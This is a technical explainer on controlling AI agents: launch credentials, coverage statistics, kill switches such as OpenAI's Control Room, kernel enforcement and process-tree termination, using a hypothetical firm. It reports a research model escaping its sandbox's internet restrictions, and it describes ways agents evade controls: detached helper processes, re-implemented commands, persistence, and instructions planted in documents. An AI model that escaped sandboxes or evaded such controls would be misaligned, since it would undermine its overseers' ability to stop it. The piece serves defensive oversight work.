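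Standards for longer delegation chains are unfinished. *AIP* reviewed four IETF drafts from early 2026 and found that none combined narrowing permissions, tracing their origin and carrying an identity between protocols. One draft linked an agent to its owner but didn't cover an agent that delegates to another, which delegates again. In another, the authorisation section read "TODO Security". *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) also points out that the most widely used token formats don't by themselves establish a complete delegation ancestry. Inside one company, it might be enough to use a simpler arrangement in which every credential for a nested agent includes the ID of the run that started it.

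The coverage figures also need to include nested agents, which Fennick's count of 100,000 weekly launches leaves out. An agent that can start another agent is a launch path like any other, so Fennick has to count that agent's launches too.

### Coverage for each path

Suppose that after some months of work, Fennick's three busiest paths issue credentials for every launch. Most notebooks do too, but 80 notebook launches a week still lack them, as do all 20 launches of the disaster-recovery job.

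| Launch path | Legitimate launches per week | With a valid credential | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster scheduler | 80,000 | 80,000 | 100% |
| Developer terminals | 15,000 | 15,000 | 100% |
| Test pipeline | 4,500 | 4,500 | 100% |
| Notebooks | 480 | 400 | 83.3% |
| Disaster-recovery job | 20 | 0 | 0% |
| All paths pooled | 100,000 | 99,900 | 99.9% |

Enforce mode would stop every recovery rehearsal, even though the pooled figure of 99.9% makes the system look ready for it. Pooled coverage weights each path by its number of launches, which has little to do with how much the company depends on that path. If Fennick fixed the recovery job completely, pooled coverage would rise only to 99.92%, so a team with a pooled target would sensibly spend its time elsewhere.

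The figure for a single path can hide the same problem. For example, all 80 uncovered notebook launches might come from one old server, with 0% coverage on that server and 100% on the others. Fennick should check whether the uncovered launches have something in common and, if so, treat them as a separate path.

The definition counts only legitimate launches, because an unauthorised agent ought to lack a credential. Suppose ten unauthorised agents start from notebooks each week and Fennick counts them as legitimate. Notebook coverage would fall from 83.3% to 81.6%, and someone under pressure to raise it might give those agents credentials. Somebody therefore has to decide whether each group of uncovered launches is legitimate before trying to cover it.

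In October 2026, CNA reported a related estimate by the AI safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research that roughly 75 to 94% of the traffic from OpenAI's internal agents was eligible for monitoring, counting only models that match or exceed GPT-5.5. The share that OpenAI actually monitored may have been lower, since eligible traffic is not necessarily monitored. The estimate is also somewhat dated. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the evaluators assessed the system as it existed on and before 21 July 2026, and OpenAI was expanding it during the review. The estimate concerns monitoring rather than launch credentials, but like any pooled figure, it doesn't identify which agents produced the ineligible traffic.

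### Counting launches without asking the issuer

Fennick can't calculate coverage from the issuer's own records, because the recovery job never requests a credential. If Fennick divided the credentials issued by the requests received, the job would be missing from both numbers and the result would be close to 100% every week.

SPIRE's records would also miscount the launches it does cover. The helper normally fetches certificates in advance and renews them at half their lifetime, so a one-hour certificate leads to about 48 signatures a day even on a machine where no agent starts. Shared token IDs cause undercounting because they make two runs look like one. The server's audit log is off by default.

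The count of launches has to come from another source. One candidate is process-start telemetry, the ordinary log of programs that start on each machine. It can reveal an agent launched through a path that nobody listed, but it doesn't label programs as agents and may not record those that start inside virtual machines.

The scheduler's job records are more exact. Fennick can match each job to a credential and get a reliable figure for 80% of its launches. But the records don't cover terminals or notebooks, and a job listed as ordinary data processing may start an agent once it is running.

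Model-access logs record the requests that programs send to a model, however those programs started. They miss an agent that uses a provider Fennick doesn't know about. One run may send hundreds of requests, and requests from an agent with no credential have no run ID to group them by. Fennick would have to group them by account, machine and time, so it could only estimate the number of runs.

Combining these records helps only if they don't all miss the same machines. If one management tool installs both SPIRE's helper and the telemetry software, a laptop that was never enrolled will have neither. Its agents will get no credentials and appear in no count, so Fennick's coverage will look complete. Network logs or purchase records might reveal the laptop.

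It also helps if the people counting don't run the issuer. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents a measure of how well the company oversees its agents' actions, and Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators monitor its figures. Fennick could have its audit team do the counting.

### How much a clean record proves

After Fennick fixes a path, it will watch for further violations. If it sees none, how much it can conclude depends on the number of launches.

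Suppose a share *p* of launches lack a credential, and launches are independent. The chance of seeing no violations in *n* launches is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is below 5% if *p* is larger than about 3/*n*. After *n* launches without a violation, Fennick can therefore say with 95% confidence that *p* is no higher than about 3/*n* (the rule of three). For the test pipeline's 4,500 weekly launches, the limit is one in 1,500.

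After one clean week, the limit on any path is about three violations a week, because 3/*n* of *n* launches is three. Three failures would be a nuisance among 4,500 test runs, but among the recovery job's 20 launches they could mean that the customer database isn't restored. Fennick would need about 300 clean launches, or 15 weeks, to get the recovery job's limit down to 1%.

Even that is probably too optimistic, because the launches may not be independent. If all 20 belong to one weekly rehearsal that reads one configuration file, they will succeed or fail together, so each week is closer to one observation than to 20. Fifteen clean weeks would then leave a limit of about 18%.

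Sampling across the whole company doesn't help with rare paths either. If Fennick inspected 1,000 of its 100,000 launches at random, it would have about an 82% chance of missing every launch from the recovery job. Fennick should sample each path separately and check every launch on the paths with the fewest launches.

A job that doesn't run during the monitoring period can't produce a violation. If a finance job starts an agent every 30 days, a 14-day monitoring period that begins at a random point in that cycle has a 16 in 30 chance, about 53%, of missing it. A 30-day period would always include a run.

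Jobs that respond to failures have no such cycle. If a job runs at random times, on average once every 30 days, a 14-day window misses it about 63% of the time and a 30-day window about 37%. Fennick would do better to trigger these jobs on purpose than to keep waiting for them.

The remaining question is how many launch paths nobody has found. Fennick's five paths are broad groups, and a detailed census would list each job queue, pipeline and notebook server separately. Suppose a census based on telemetry finds 40 paths, another based on interviews with every team finds 30, and 24 appear in both.

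Ecologists use such overlaps to estimate animal populations. The interviews found 30 paths, including 24 of the 40 that telemetry had found, or 60%. If those 30 are also 60% of all paths, the total is about 50. Together, the two censuses found 46 paths (40 + 30 − 24), leaving about four that neither found.

This works only if the two censuses miss paths independently. In practice, both tend to find the busy paths and miss the obscure ones, so the estimate comes out too low. If Fennick also had 20 paths in personal cloud accounts that neither method could detect, the calculation would still give 50 when the true number was 70. The estimate can also come out too high if the censuses cover different places, because that shrinks the overlap regardless of how many paths are hidden. Fennick should treat four as a reason to keep looking, perhaps with a third method such as checking provider bills.

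### Misused, copied and missing credentials

Even perfect coverage doesn't make agents safe, because an agent with a valid credential may still follow malicious instructions hidden in a document it reads. *Federating Trust Perimeters* (2026) states that SPIFFE "strictly solves authentication", meaning that it establishes which program is asking but not what that program should be allowed to do. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* argues that this limitation matters more for agents than for ordinary software, because an agent's identity isn't enough to predict its behavior.

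Silverlock proposes checking every action against the task and what the agent has already read. In his finance example, one of the ledgers contains a planted note with instructions to attach the full account history to a support case. The original grant allowed support cases, but the system removed the support operation before giving the agent the protected settlement report. The agent's later request therefore fails, although its credential is still valid. This control is separate from the launch credential, and it limits what an agent can do with the data rather than proving that the agent is well behaved.

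A copied credential lets an unauthorised agent pass as an authorised one. SPIRE's tokens work for whoever holds them, and SPIFFE's *JWT SVID* warns that an attacker can reuse a stolen one. It recommends an early expiry time, which reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because an agent can send many requests even in five minutes.

A stronger defence is to tie the credential to a secret key, so that a copy is useless without the key. In Silverlock's design the harness holds the key and the model never receives it, so the model can't be tricked into revealing it. DPoP, one standard he suggests for this, requires a new proof for each request. The proof covers the request's address and method but not its contents, so the harness must make sure it sends exactly what the access engine approved. The defence also fails if an attacker controls the harness.

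Copying can also distort the coverage figures, because an unauthorised agent with a copied credential looks like a covered launch. Fennick could search for a credential used by two process trees, but a match proves little if its tokens can legitimately share an ID. If each run has a separate credential, a match is worth investigating, and the process records should show whether the credential was copied or inherited.

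Any coverage figure goes out of date. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that the number of active users of OpenAI's Codex grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. Growth was fastest outside its initial audience of software developers. The data cover one company's product, and OpenAI employed or paid most of the researchers. Still, if use spreads this way within a company, new launch paths are likely to appear in departments that there was little reason to include in the last census.

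Suppose Fennick reaches 100% on all its paths, and the following week the marketing team installs an agent that starts 60 times. Pooled coverage falls only to 99.94%, but the new path has 0% coverage, so enforcement would block all its launches. Alerts on records with an unknown launch path may reveal the new path sooner. Fennick can also build credential issuance into the templates that teams copy when they set up a notebook server or a pipeline, so that new paths of those kinds start out covered. It still has to repeat the census, because some agents, like the marketing team's, come from outside and use no template.

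## Denying a launch or cutting off the model

Once every launch path issues credentials, Fennick can switch its control to enforce mode. The control can then respond to a violation by denying what the agent or its launcher asked for, or by terminating running processes. Denial is easier to reverse, because Fennick can grant a refused request later but usually can't restore a killed process to its earlier state. The weakness of denial is that it always leaves something running.

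### Three forms of denial

The control can first intervene at launch. If a notebook tries to start an agent that has no credential, the control blocks the launch before any of the agent's code runs. The launcher keeps running and receives an error. In a notebook, the analyst sees the error, but if the launcher is another agent, its model processes the error and selects the next action.

According to OpenAI's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI*, the company's research clusters already have a checkpoint at this stage, where Kubernetes admission policies control the privileges and network access of research workloads. Those policies don't cover who authorised a workload, but a credential check could use the same checkpoint.

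The control can also let the agent run and block a single action. OpenShell, part of NVIDIA's software for running agents in a sandbox, does this with network connections. NVIDIA's *Approve or Deny Agent Network Requests* explains that OpenShell intercepts requests to addresses outside the sandbox's policy and shows them to an operator. If the operator refuses, the agent receives a network error, according to NVIDIA's *Which Runtime Surfaces Blocked AI Agent Network Requests to an Operator*. The agent keeps running and can try something else.

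Whether an agent should get the chance to try another route depends on why it broke the rule. In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) present a system that enforces rules on agents from inside the Linux kernel and can respond to a violation in two ways. "Block" refuses an operation before it happens and leaves the process alive. "Kill" terminates the process just after the operation, so that it can't try another route. They suggest blocking an agent that writes to the wrong folder by mistake and killing a compromised one that writes outside its sandbox. Killing is harsher, but because it comes after the operation, it may not prevent the first write.

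The third form is to withhold the model output the agent depends on. Without it, the agent can't choose another action, but its harness keeps running, and so does anything the agent started earlier.

| What the control refuses | What stops | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| The launch | The new agent, before it does anything | The program or agent that tried to start it |
| One action | That command, file write or connection | The agent, which can try something else |
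| Model output | The agent's next decision | The harness, and any commands and servers it has started |

### How Control Room stops a job

OpenAI announced Control Room on 9 November 2026 as a way to refuse model output across its research. OpenAI's *Control Room* states that the system connects every research workload that uses a model, including data processing and sampling agents for training and evaluation. The system doesn't replace the controls on OpenAI's products. Raj reports that the products run on more centralised infrastructure that already has ways to take a model down.

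To stop a job, a person or a monitoring system sends Control Room an order with the identifier the job received when it registered. The inference engines then refuse the job's further requests. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* adds that an order covers all the models and engines the job uses, so an agent can't escape it by switching to another model within the same job.

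None of this requires the job to cooperate. If the stop mechanism were part of the research code, an agent with permission to edit that code might break it, intentionally or not. This is another reason to put the check at the inference layer.

The identifier also determines which agents an order cuts off. If 200 agents run under one job identifier, an order issued because one of them misbehaves also cuts off the other 199. An operator may want this if the agents can communicate with one another. Fennick plans to give each run a separate credential, which would let it stop one agent at a time. It would then need a way to find and stop the others quickly if they were working together.

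### Where the 35 seconds come from

The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from the engines' cached permissions. If an engine handles 100 requests a second from a job and reuses each permission for 30 seconds, it sends one query for every 3,000 requests. But if a stop order arrives one second after a query, the engine will keep serving the job for another 29 seconds.

OpenAI wants to reduce the delay to zero, ETV Bharat reports. A shorter cache would reduce the delay but require more queries. Control Room could also send each stop order directly to the engines, but an engine that missed the order would need another way to receive it.

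An agent that acts every five seconds could take about seven more actions in 35 seconds, and 20 such agents sharing the job's identifier could take about 140. Errico writes that agents can make hundreds of tool calls a minute. At 200 a minute, a single agent could make about 117 calls in 35 seconds. Seven edits to a draft would do no harm, but an agent needs only one action to publish a malicious package.

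The shutdown time is counted only from when Control Room receives the order, and deciding to send one can take far longer. In September 2026, an OpenAI research model found a gap in the internet restrictions on its training sandbox and reached an outside chatbot. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that OpenAI's monitoring detected this and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, but staff did not shut the run down by hand until about 2.5 hours later. OpenAI said the run "did not stop automatically as expected", which left people unsure whether they should stop it.

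An agent that acts every five seconds can take 1,800 actions in 2.5 hours. Cutting the technical delay from 35 seconds to zero would have prevented only seven of them. Fennick should therefore decide in advance who can stop an agent and on what evidence. It could also stop a flagged run automatically unless a reviewer clears it within a fixed time, so that the run stops if reviewers are unsure what to do.

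OpenAI now has a second model monitor the training of all its frontier models, and The Insider reports that this monitor can order Control Room to stop a job. OpenAI estimates that continuous monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed for the workloads it covers, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

The 35-second figure also comes from OpenAI. CIOL notes that the company has not disclosed independent results on how Control Room performs under different conditions, how many jobs it has stopped, or how many false alerts led to interventions. The design makes the claim plausible, but outsiders can't yet tell how often the system stops the right job.

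### When the control itself is down

If a control that every agent depends on breaks, it can stop them all. Fennick has to choose between a fail-closed design, which refuses everything when the control is down, and a fail-open design, which lets everything through.

Fennick starts about 595 agents an hour on average. If its launch check is down for two hours, a fail-closed design refuses nearly 1,200 launches, almost all of them legitimate. A fail-open design lets them all go ahead unchecked, including any unauthorised ones. The business notices a fail-closed outage immediately, but it may never notice a fail-open one unless somebody monitors the check itself.

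A fail-closed outage has a larger effect when access is enforced at the model, because it also halts agents that are already running as soon as the engines' cached permissions expire. Every agent at Fennick could stop within a minute, including some that are halfway through changing a database.

The main argument for failing closed is that somebody may cause the outage on purpose. If a control fails open, an attacker who can crash it can get past it without a credential. An agent might also crash it by flooding it with requests, without intending to evade anything. CIOL reports that the agents in the July incident at OpenAI exploited weaknesses in shared research infrastructure, so agents may be able to reach the systems that control them. The Insider reports that if a fault or an attacker brings the service down, Control Room blocks all model requests until it recovers.

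At the time of the announcement, this fail-closed rule applied to research on frontier models, and OpenAI planned to extend it to the remaining research within days. The most capable models got the strictest setting first, although interrupting them presumably hurts OpenAI the most.

Fennick's disaster-recovery job is the best argument against failing closed everywhere. A failure that takes down the customer database may also take down the credential service. The control would then block the agent meant to restore both. Recovery would stall until a person bypassed Fennick's own control, probably in a hurry.

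Signed credentials can make the choice less stark. A machine that already has the issuer's public key can verify a signature without contacting the issuer, so agents with unexpired credentials can continue during an outage, while the control still refuses anything without one. New agents can't get credentials until the issuer returns, and a machine may miss a revocation made just before the outage. Even so, Fennick would lose much less than if every check needed a response from the issuer.

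### What agents do after a refusal

Operating systems usually give little explanation when they refuse an operation. Linux often returns only the error EPERM, which means "operation not permitted". A program will normally stop or run its fallback code, but an agent has to guess what the error means and may conclude that it has hit a technical fault it should work around.

ActPlane attaches a reason to each rule and passes that reason to the agent when the rule fires. One rule forbids the agent from committing code (saving it to the project's permanent history) unless the tests have passed since the last edit. An agent that breaks this rule learns which rule it broke and which test command to run before committing.

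To test whether this helps, Zheng and colleagues took 38 rules from 15 real software projects and had a coding agent write five sequences of actions for each. Two sequences obeyed the rule and three broke it: one openly, one through a script, and one through a file that looked harmless. The researchers replayed all 190 sequences with enforcement on and let the tested agent continue for up to five more steps. A language model then judged whether the agent had ended up following the rule.

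| Result | With explanations | Without explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Violations detected, out of 114 | 88 | 86 |
| Detected violations after which the agent complied | 86 | 27 |
| Legitimate sequences wrongly disrupted, out of 76 | 18 | 1 |

Both versions detected about the same number of violations, so nearly all the gain came from how the agents responded. They complied after 98% of detections when given an explanation and after 31% when given a bare refusal.

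A good explanation makes a correct refusal more effective, but the last row of the table suggests that it probably does the same for a mistaken one. Zheng and colleagues attribute 17 of the 18 disruptions to rules that were too broad. But if the version without explanations used the same rules, it should have refused much the same actions. A likely reason for the difference is that agents believed the explanations even when they were wrong, and gave up legitimate work that they would otherwise have completed.

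The rules in this experiment mostly covered good working practice, and the agents had little reason to resist them. An agent that needs a nested agent to finish its task has more reason to look for a way around a denied launch. Five extra steps are also too few to show what such an agent would do over several hours.

ActPlane's best-known safety figure comes from a different experiment, which didn't isolate the effect of explanations. It used 361 workplace and personal-assistant tasks that an agent can complete only by causing some harm, such as leaking passwords or wiping a system's configuration. Before each task, a separate model wrote rules based on the task's description. Without enforcement, agents behaved unsafely in 106 tasks. With the rules loaded, ActPlane terminated the unsafe operation in 78 of those tasks (74%).

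The rules also fired in 16% of the tasks that agents had completed safely without them. That is a high rate of interference, though perhaps some of those tasks should not have been completed at all. The 74% might also be lower in ordinary use, because the task descriptions here often named the dangerous file or command. When an agent goes wrong halfway through a harmless task, the rule writer has no such clue.

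Running the checks adds little run time. ActPlane slowed a replay of an agent's tool actions by 1.9% and a much heavier job, building the Linux kernel, by up to 8.4%. Zheng and colleagues measured this with rules loaded but none triggered, so the figures exclude the time an agent spends recovering from a refusal.

Recovery need not hurt the work overall. In a third experiment, on 21 coding tasks, agents under ActPlane scored 9.9 points higher on doing what the user asked than agents with no enforcement. The researchers chose these tasks from a benchmark of 217 because they contained rules that the kernel could enforce, so the gain may not carry over to other tasks.

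### Limits on repeated attempts

An agent may retry a denied request indefinitely. *Codex CLI Auto-Review Internals* (Vaughan, 2026) describes circuit breakers that protect OpenAI's Codex from runaway loops of denials. In Codex's automatic review mode, a second agent decides on requests that would normally need a person's approval. This reviewer can't open network access or add to the folders the first agent may write to, so the first agent can't get a looser sandbox by persuading it.

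When Anthropic's Claude Code uses a classifier to approve its actions, it goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. The two limits catch different problems. If the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless commands, an agent would need to issue about 5,000 of them to reach 20 blocks through these errors alone. Three wrongful blocks in a row would almost never happen if the errors were independent, so such a run probably means that the agent keeps trying versions of the same thing or that the classifier has misunderstood the task, and a person should look in either case.

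At Fennick, most agents run from the scheduler with no user to ask, so a limit on them has to end the run, or pause it and alert someone. OpenAI chose to pause runs in a system it built for a model that works on long tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that persistence gives such models more opportunities to take unwanted actions. During limited internal use, OpenAI saw failures that its earlier tests had missed and suspended access to the model.

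Before restoring access, OpenAI added a monitor that examines the whole session rather than one action at a time. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can resume it after a false alarm. This makes a false alarm much less disruptive than it would be if the monitor terminated the session. OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of sessions in which the model had previously misbehaved. They caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. However, a replay of known failures is a fairly easy test.

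Fennick's own refusal message could state that the agent lacks a launch credential and that a person must start it through an approved path. The agent shouldn't be able to obtain a credential just by asking, because any unauthorised agent could then follow the instructions and become authorised. If Fennick detects signs that an agent has been compromised, the message should reveal less, and termination is probably a better response than advice.

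### What the kernel can't judge

In ActPlane's 190 sequences, controls that only inspected the agent's tool calls detected 34% to 40% of violations, and almost none of those hidden inside innocent-looking files. ActPlane's kernel-level control detected 77%, because the kernel handles every file, process and connection, however the agent arranges them.

The kernel handles operations without information about their purpose. Errico argues that whether many actions are acceptable depends on what the user asked for and what the agent did earlier. His example is an agent that may read customer records and send email. Either action alone is fine, but together they could leak the records to an outsider. Deleting database records looks dangerous, but is correct if the user has asked the agent to clean up test data. A kernel that detects only that a process is opening a connection can't distinguish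 these cases.

ActPlane solves part of this problem. It attaches a label to any process that reads a sensitive file and passes the label on to whatever that process starts or writes. A rule can then refuse network connections from any process with the label. This blocks the leak in Errico's example if the records are in a file, but it would also stop an agent from sending a customer their own record at the user's request. A long-running agent may also accumulate so many labels that the kernel starts refusing harmless work.

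The kernel cannot check for some kinds of harm. In the 28 unsafe tasks that ActPlane missed, the harm was in a chat message, the contents of a file, or another service, such as a change to a database. An agent can also get around a rule that forbids a particular program by name, such as the standard `git` command, by writing its own version. The kernel would still detect that version's file writes and connections.

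Enforcing rules also requires facts that the kernel doesn't have. Zheng and colleagues collected 1,361 rules from the instruction files that 64 popular projects give their coding agents. The kernel could in principle enforce 607 of them, or 45%. Many of the rest concerned style or the contents of files. Of the 1,127 rules about something a computer could observe, only about a quarter named the exact files and commands. For example, a kernel can't enforce "Run the full test suite" until somebody specifies the command.

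Errico proposes a further verdict, "defer", which holds an action when a control lacks the information to decide. For example, if an agent starts replacing a set of passwords outside the usual maintenance hours, a person could check before it continues. Too many deferrals would recreate the problem of unread alerts, since people who face constant requests begin to approve them automatically. Errico also cites research in which attackers forged the approval prompts themselves.

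Fennick's credential rule avoids most of these difficulties because it checks only whether a credential is valid, which doesn't depend on what the user wanted. For the same reason, the rule can't stop an authorised agent from leaking the customer records.

### False denials and emergency bypasses

Even a simple rule will sometimes block legitimate work, and the damage depends on when that happens. An agent that Fennick refuses at launch has changed nothing, so somebody can fix the credential and start it again. An agent that loses its model halfway through moving a database may leave half the tables in each place. Fennick could reduce this risk by giving a running agent a short grace period when its credential fails to renew, and alerting an engineer in the meantime. However, the grace period would also let a copied credential work for a little longer. Revoked credentials should not get a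 grace period.

People who lose work to a control will ask for a way around it, and sometimes they will be right. If Fennick's recovery agent can't start during a real disaster, someone has to be able to let it through. An operator who hasn't planned for this will probably turn the control off.

An emergency exception is dangerous if it stays in place after the emergency ends. If an engineer switches the scheduler back to monitor mode at two in the morning and forgets about it, 80,000 launches a week go unchecked from then on. Because everything still works, nobody complains the way they would within hours of a false denial.

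Small exceptions can also last longer than people expect. When an operator approves a new network address in OpenShell, OpenShell adds it to the running sandbox's policy. One NVIDIA page describes this as an exception for the current session, but NVIDIA's *What's the best way to require human approval* specifies that the approval survives restarts and disappears only when someone destroys and recreates the sandbox. If a team keeps one sandbox for six months, an address approved for a single download could stay open the whole time.

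A safer bypass for Fennick would be an emergency credential that works only for the recovery job and expires after four hours. Two people would have to release it, and every use would alert the security team. Fennick would need to sign the credential in advance and store it somewhere that doesn't depend on the credential service. No agent should be able to read it there, since an agent that has just been refused may use any credential it finds.

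When a forgotten bypass expires, the result is a refusal, which somebody will notice. Expiry also creates the risk that the emergency credential will have expired or broken by the time Fennick needs it. The recovery job already runs 20 rehearsals a week, so Fennick could start one of them with the credential service switched off.

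## Terminating a process tree

Refusing an agent's requests leaves its programs running, so an operator who wants to stop everything also has to terminate the process tree. Enforce mode targets rogue process trees, which are those running an agent without valid authorisation. The term "rogue" does not imply bad intent, as the owner may be an analyst whose notebook server somebody forgot to update. The control has to identify every process in the tree, and some methods miss some of them.

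### Four processes and how to find them

Suppose a rogue agent at Fennick is running as process 400. It starts a shell, process 410, to build some software, and the shell starts the build as process 420. The build needs a helper that watches files for changes, so the shell also runs a launcher, process 425. The launcher starts the helper as process 430 and then exits.

Killing process 400 stops the agent from choosing further actions, but child processes on Linux normally keep running after their parent is killed, so the shell, the build and the helper continue.

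Linux records each process's parent, so the control can follow the tree from 400 to 410 and then to 420, but it won't find 430. When the launcher exited, Linux gave the helper a new parent, usually process 1, the first program the system starts, so no link now leads from 400 to 430. The helper isn't necessarily hiding, since background services have long detached themselves this way to outlive the terminal that started them. The control could also miss a program that the build starts just after the control has listed the build's children.

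A process group is a set of processes that share a group ID. Shells use groups so that Ctrl-C can stop every program in a command at once. A session is a set of process groups, usually everything somebody started from one terminal login. A child process begins in its parent's group and session, but it can create new ones for itself without special permission, and background helpers often do.

A control group, or cgroup, is harder to leave. A child process starts in its parent's cgroup and stays there even if it gets a new parent or starts a new session. To move to another cgroup, a process needs permission to change the cgroups involved, which the operator can withhold.

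| Process | Current parent | Process group | Session | Cgroup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 400 | Scheduler | 400 | 400 | Run A |
| Shell 410 | 400 | 410 | 400 | Run A |
| Build 420 | 410 | 410 | 400 | Run A |
| Helper 430 | Process 1 | 430 | 430 | Run A |

If Fennick killed process group 410, the shell and the build would end but the agent would keep running. Killing everything in session 400 would end three of the four processes, as would walking the tree and killing each process found, but only the cgroup contains all four.

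A container gives programs their own view of the file system, the network and the list of running processes. On Linux it normally has a cgroup. It also has its own process 1, and when that exits, Linux kills every other process on the container's list. Killing a container therefore ends all of those processes, but some may belong to other agents, and the agent being stopped may have more processes in other containers.

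The closest Windows equivalent to a cgroup is a job object, which groups processes so that an administrator can limit or terminate them together. Child processes join their parent's job by default. A process can't leave a job, but an administrator can configure the job so that new children start outside it.

Cgroups and job objects both miss programs that another service starts at the agent's request. If the agent uses its shell to start a Docker container, Docker's background service starts the container outside the agent's cgroup. The same happens if the agent schedules a program through the system's timer service. On Windows, a program started through Windows Management Instrumentation, an administration service, doesn't join the job of the program that requested it. Fennick could deny its agents access to these services, or make each service record the run ID with each request.

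### Creating the group before the agent starts

Fennick has to create the cgroup before the agent starts its first child, because moving process 400 into a new cgroup later would leave the other three processes where they were. A Windows launcher can avoid this problem by creating the agent suspended, adding it to a job and then letting it run.

This should be simple for Fennick's scheduler, because Kubernetes and Slurm can already put each job in its own cgroup. Terminals are harder because an agent on a Linux laptop may share a cgroup with the terminal window and everything else the engineer is running in it. An agent running under the engineer's account could often move processes between the cgroups of that account's login session, so Fennick would need a launcher with higher privileges to create a cgroup that the account can't change. Macs have neither cgroups nor job objects, so engineers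 who use them would have to run their agents inside a Linux virtual machine, or Fennick would have to accept that a kill may miss some processes.

Fennick could divide the group further. *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied 144 software engineering tasks in which Claude Code ran with one of two models. Its system arranges cgroups in a hierarchy that follows the agent's tool calls, such as test runs. The hierarchy is meant for managing memory and processor time, but an operator could also use it to kill one runaway test without ending the whole agent.

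### From a polite request to a forced kill

On Linux, an administrator stops a process by sending it a signal. SIGTERM is a request to stop, and the program can save its work first or ignore the request. SIGKILL ends the program without letting it run any more of its own code. Many tools send SIGTERM, wait, and then send SIGKILL to any process still running. By default, Docker waits 10 seconds and Kubernetes waits 30.

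The wait suits a legitimate agent whose credential has expired, since the agent may be able to close a database cleanly. It is a poor choice for an unrecognised agent, which can keep acting until the wait ends.

For an unrecognised agent, Fennick can freeze the cgroup first. This halts every process in the cgroup and in any cgroups nested inside it. The processes stay in memory but can't start anything new. SIGKILL works on a frozen process, but SIGTERM gets no response until somebody unfreezes it, so Fennick has to decide at the outset whether to send SIGTERM or freeze.

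| Step | Linux | Windows |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the program to stop | Send SIGTERM | Send a close message to its window or a Ctrl-Break event to its console |
| Halt everything | Write 1 to `cgroup.freeze` | No documented equivalent for a whole job |
| Force it to end | Write 1 to `cgroup.kill` | Call `TerminateJobObject` |
| Confirm that it has gone | Check that `cgroup.events` shows `populated 0` | Check that the job has no active processes |

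Zheng and colleagues note that `cgroup.kill` also handles processes that start while the kill is under way, so Fennick doesn't need the freeze to make the kill complete. Linux added `cgroup.kill` in 2021, and on older systems an administrator has to freeze the group, list its members and kill them one by one. The freeze is still useful on newer systems because it gives Fennick time to save evidence and revoke credentials, and Fennick can reverse it if the alarm turns out to be false.

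The last step matters because a process can survive SIGKILL for a while. A process waiting on a failed network disk may not die until the wait ends, which sometimes requires restarting the machine. Fennick's control should keep checking until the group is empty and alert an engineer if that takes longer than, say, ten seconds.

### When the kill comes too late

Tetragon, an open-source tool, also enforces rules from inside the Linux kernel, and its kill response, like ActPlane's, can come too late to prevent a violation. A Tetragon rule can watch for a particular system call, which is a program's request to the kernel to do something such as write to a file or send data over the network. If the rule responds with SIGKILL, the process won't run any more of its own code, but the kernel may already be handling the call and can finish it before the process dies.

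If helper 430 sends a short file of passwords to an outside server in a single call, a rule that only kills processes could terminate the helper too late to protect Fennick from the leak.

To prevent the leak, the rule also has to refuse the call. Tetragon's Override action does this by making the kernel skip the call and return an error. With both actions in one rule, the passwords stay on the machine and the helper dies before it can try another route. Override needs a kernel built to support it and works only at certain points in the kernel, so Fennick should test it on every type of machine it uses. Where Override isn't available, the control would have to refuse the connection elsewhere, perhaps at a network proxy.

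### Stop, revoke, block relaunch, verify

Killing every process in the tree still doesn't undo what the agent has already done. Files it deleted stay deleted, and a package it published stays public. Jobs it submitted to the scheduler continue on other machines. A token it copied elsewhere still works until it expires or somebody revokes it.

ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* describes similar concerns from a May 2026 workshop held by NIST, the US standards agency, with more than 400 attendees. Participants warned that isolating one machine may not contain an agent that can use several tools and connected services. NIST's report lists credential revocation and containment based on what an agent has permission to reach as areas that need more attention.

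After stopping the processes, Fennick has to revoke the agent's credentials, block it from starting again and check that nothing is still acting for it.

If the agent had a launch credential, revoking it affects only one run, but other secrets are harder to deal with. If the agent read a file containing a database password, Fennick has to change the password, which breaks all the other programs that use it until somebody updates them. The database's logs may show whether the agent used the password, but not whether it kept a copy.

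To block a relaunch, Fennick has to suspend the job itself or the template that authorises it. Revoking one credential is not enough, because the scheduler can start the same job again and request a new credential.

Many systems automatically restart failed programs and can't distinguish a deliberate kill from a crash. Kubernetes's long-standing default is to wait 10 seconds before restarting a failed container, then double the wait after each failure, up to five minutes. If Fennick's control took 20 seconds to find and kill each new copy of an agent, the agent would start about 270 times a day and run for a total of 90 minutes. Deleting the container may not help if a controller is configured to keep one copy running. Before killing the agent, the control should set that controller to stop replacing it. The control should also alert an engineer if it kills the same program twice in an hour.

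An agent might also set up a way to restart after it is terminated. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* advises operators to map and restrict possible "persistence mechanisms" in advance. Three US government agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, published this voluntary guide on 16 October 2026, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. ("Super intelligence" is the guide's term for the AI systems it covers.) It singles out channels through which an agent could copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) or run a model that nobody is monitoring. If Fennick rents its models from a provider, it has no weights for an agent to copy. An analyst's key for another provider's model would be a bigger worry, because a script on another machine could use the key to continue the agent's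 work.

The guide also recommends single-use infrastructure where possible. If every agent runs on a temporary virtual machine, Fennick can delete the whole machine, including any timers, hidden scripts or altered settings that the agent left on it. Deleting the machine is more reliable than searching a shared server for them, but it doesn't undo anything the agent changed elsewhere.

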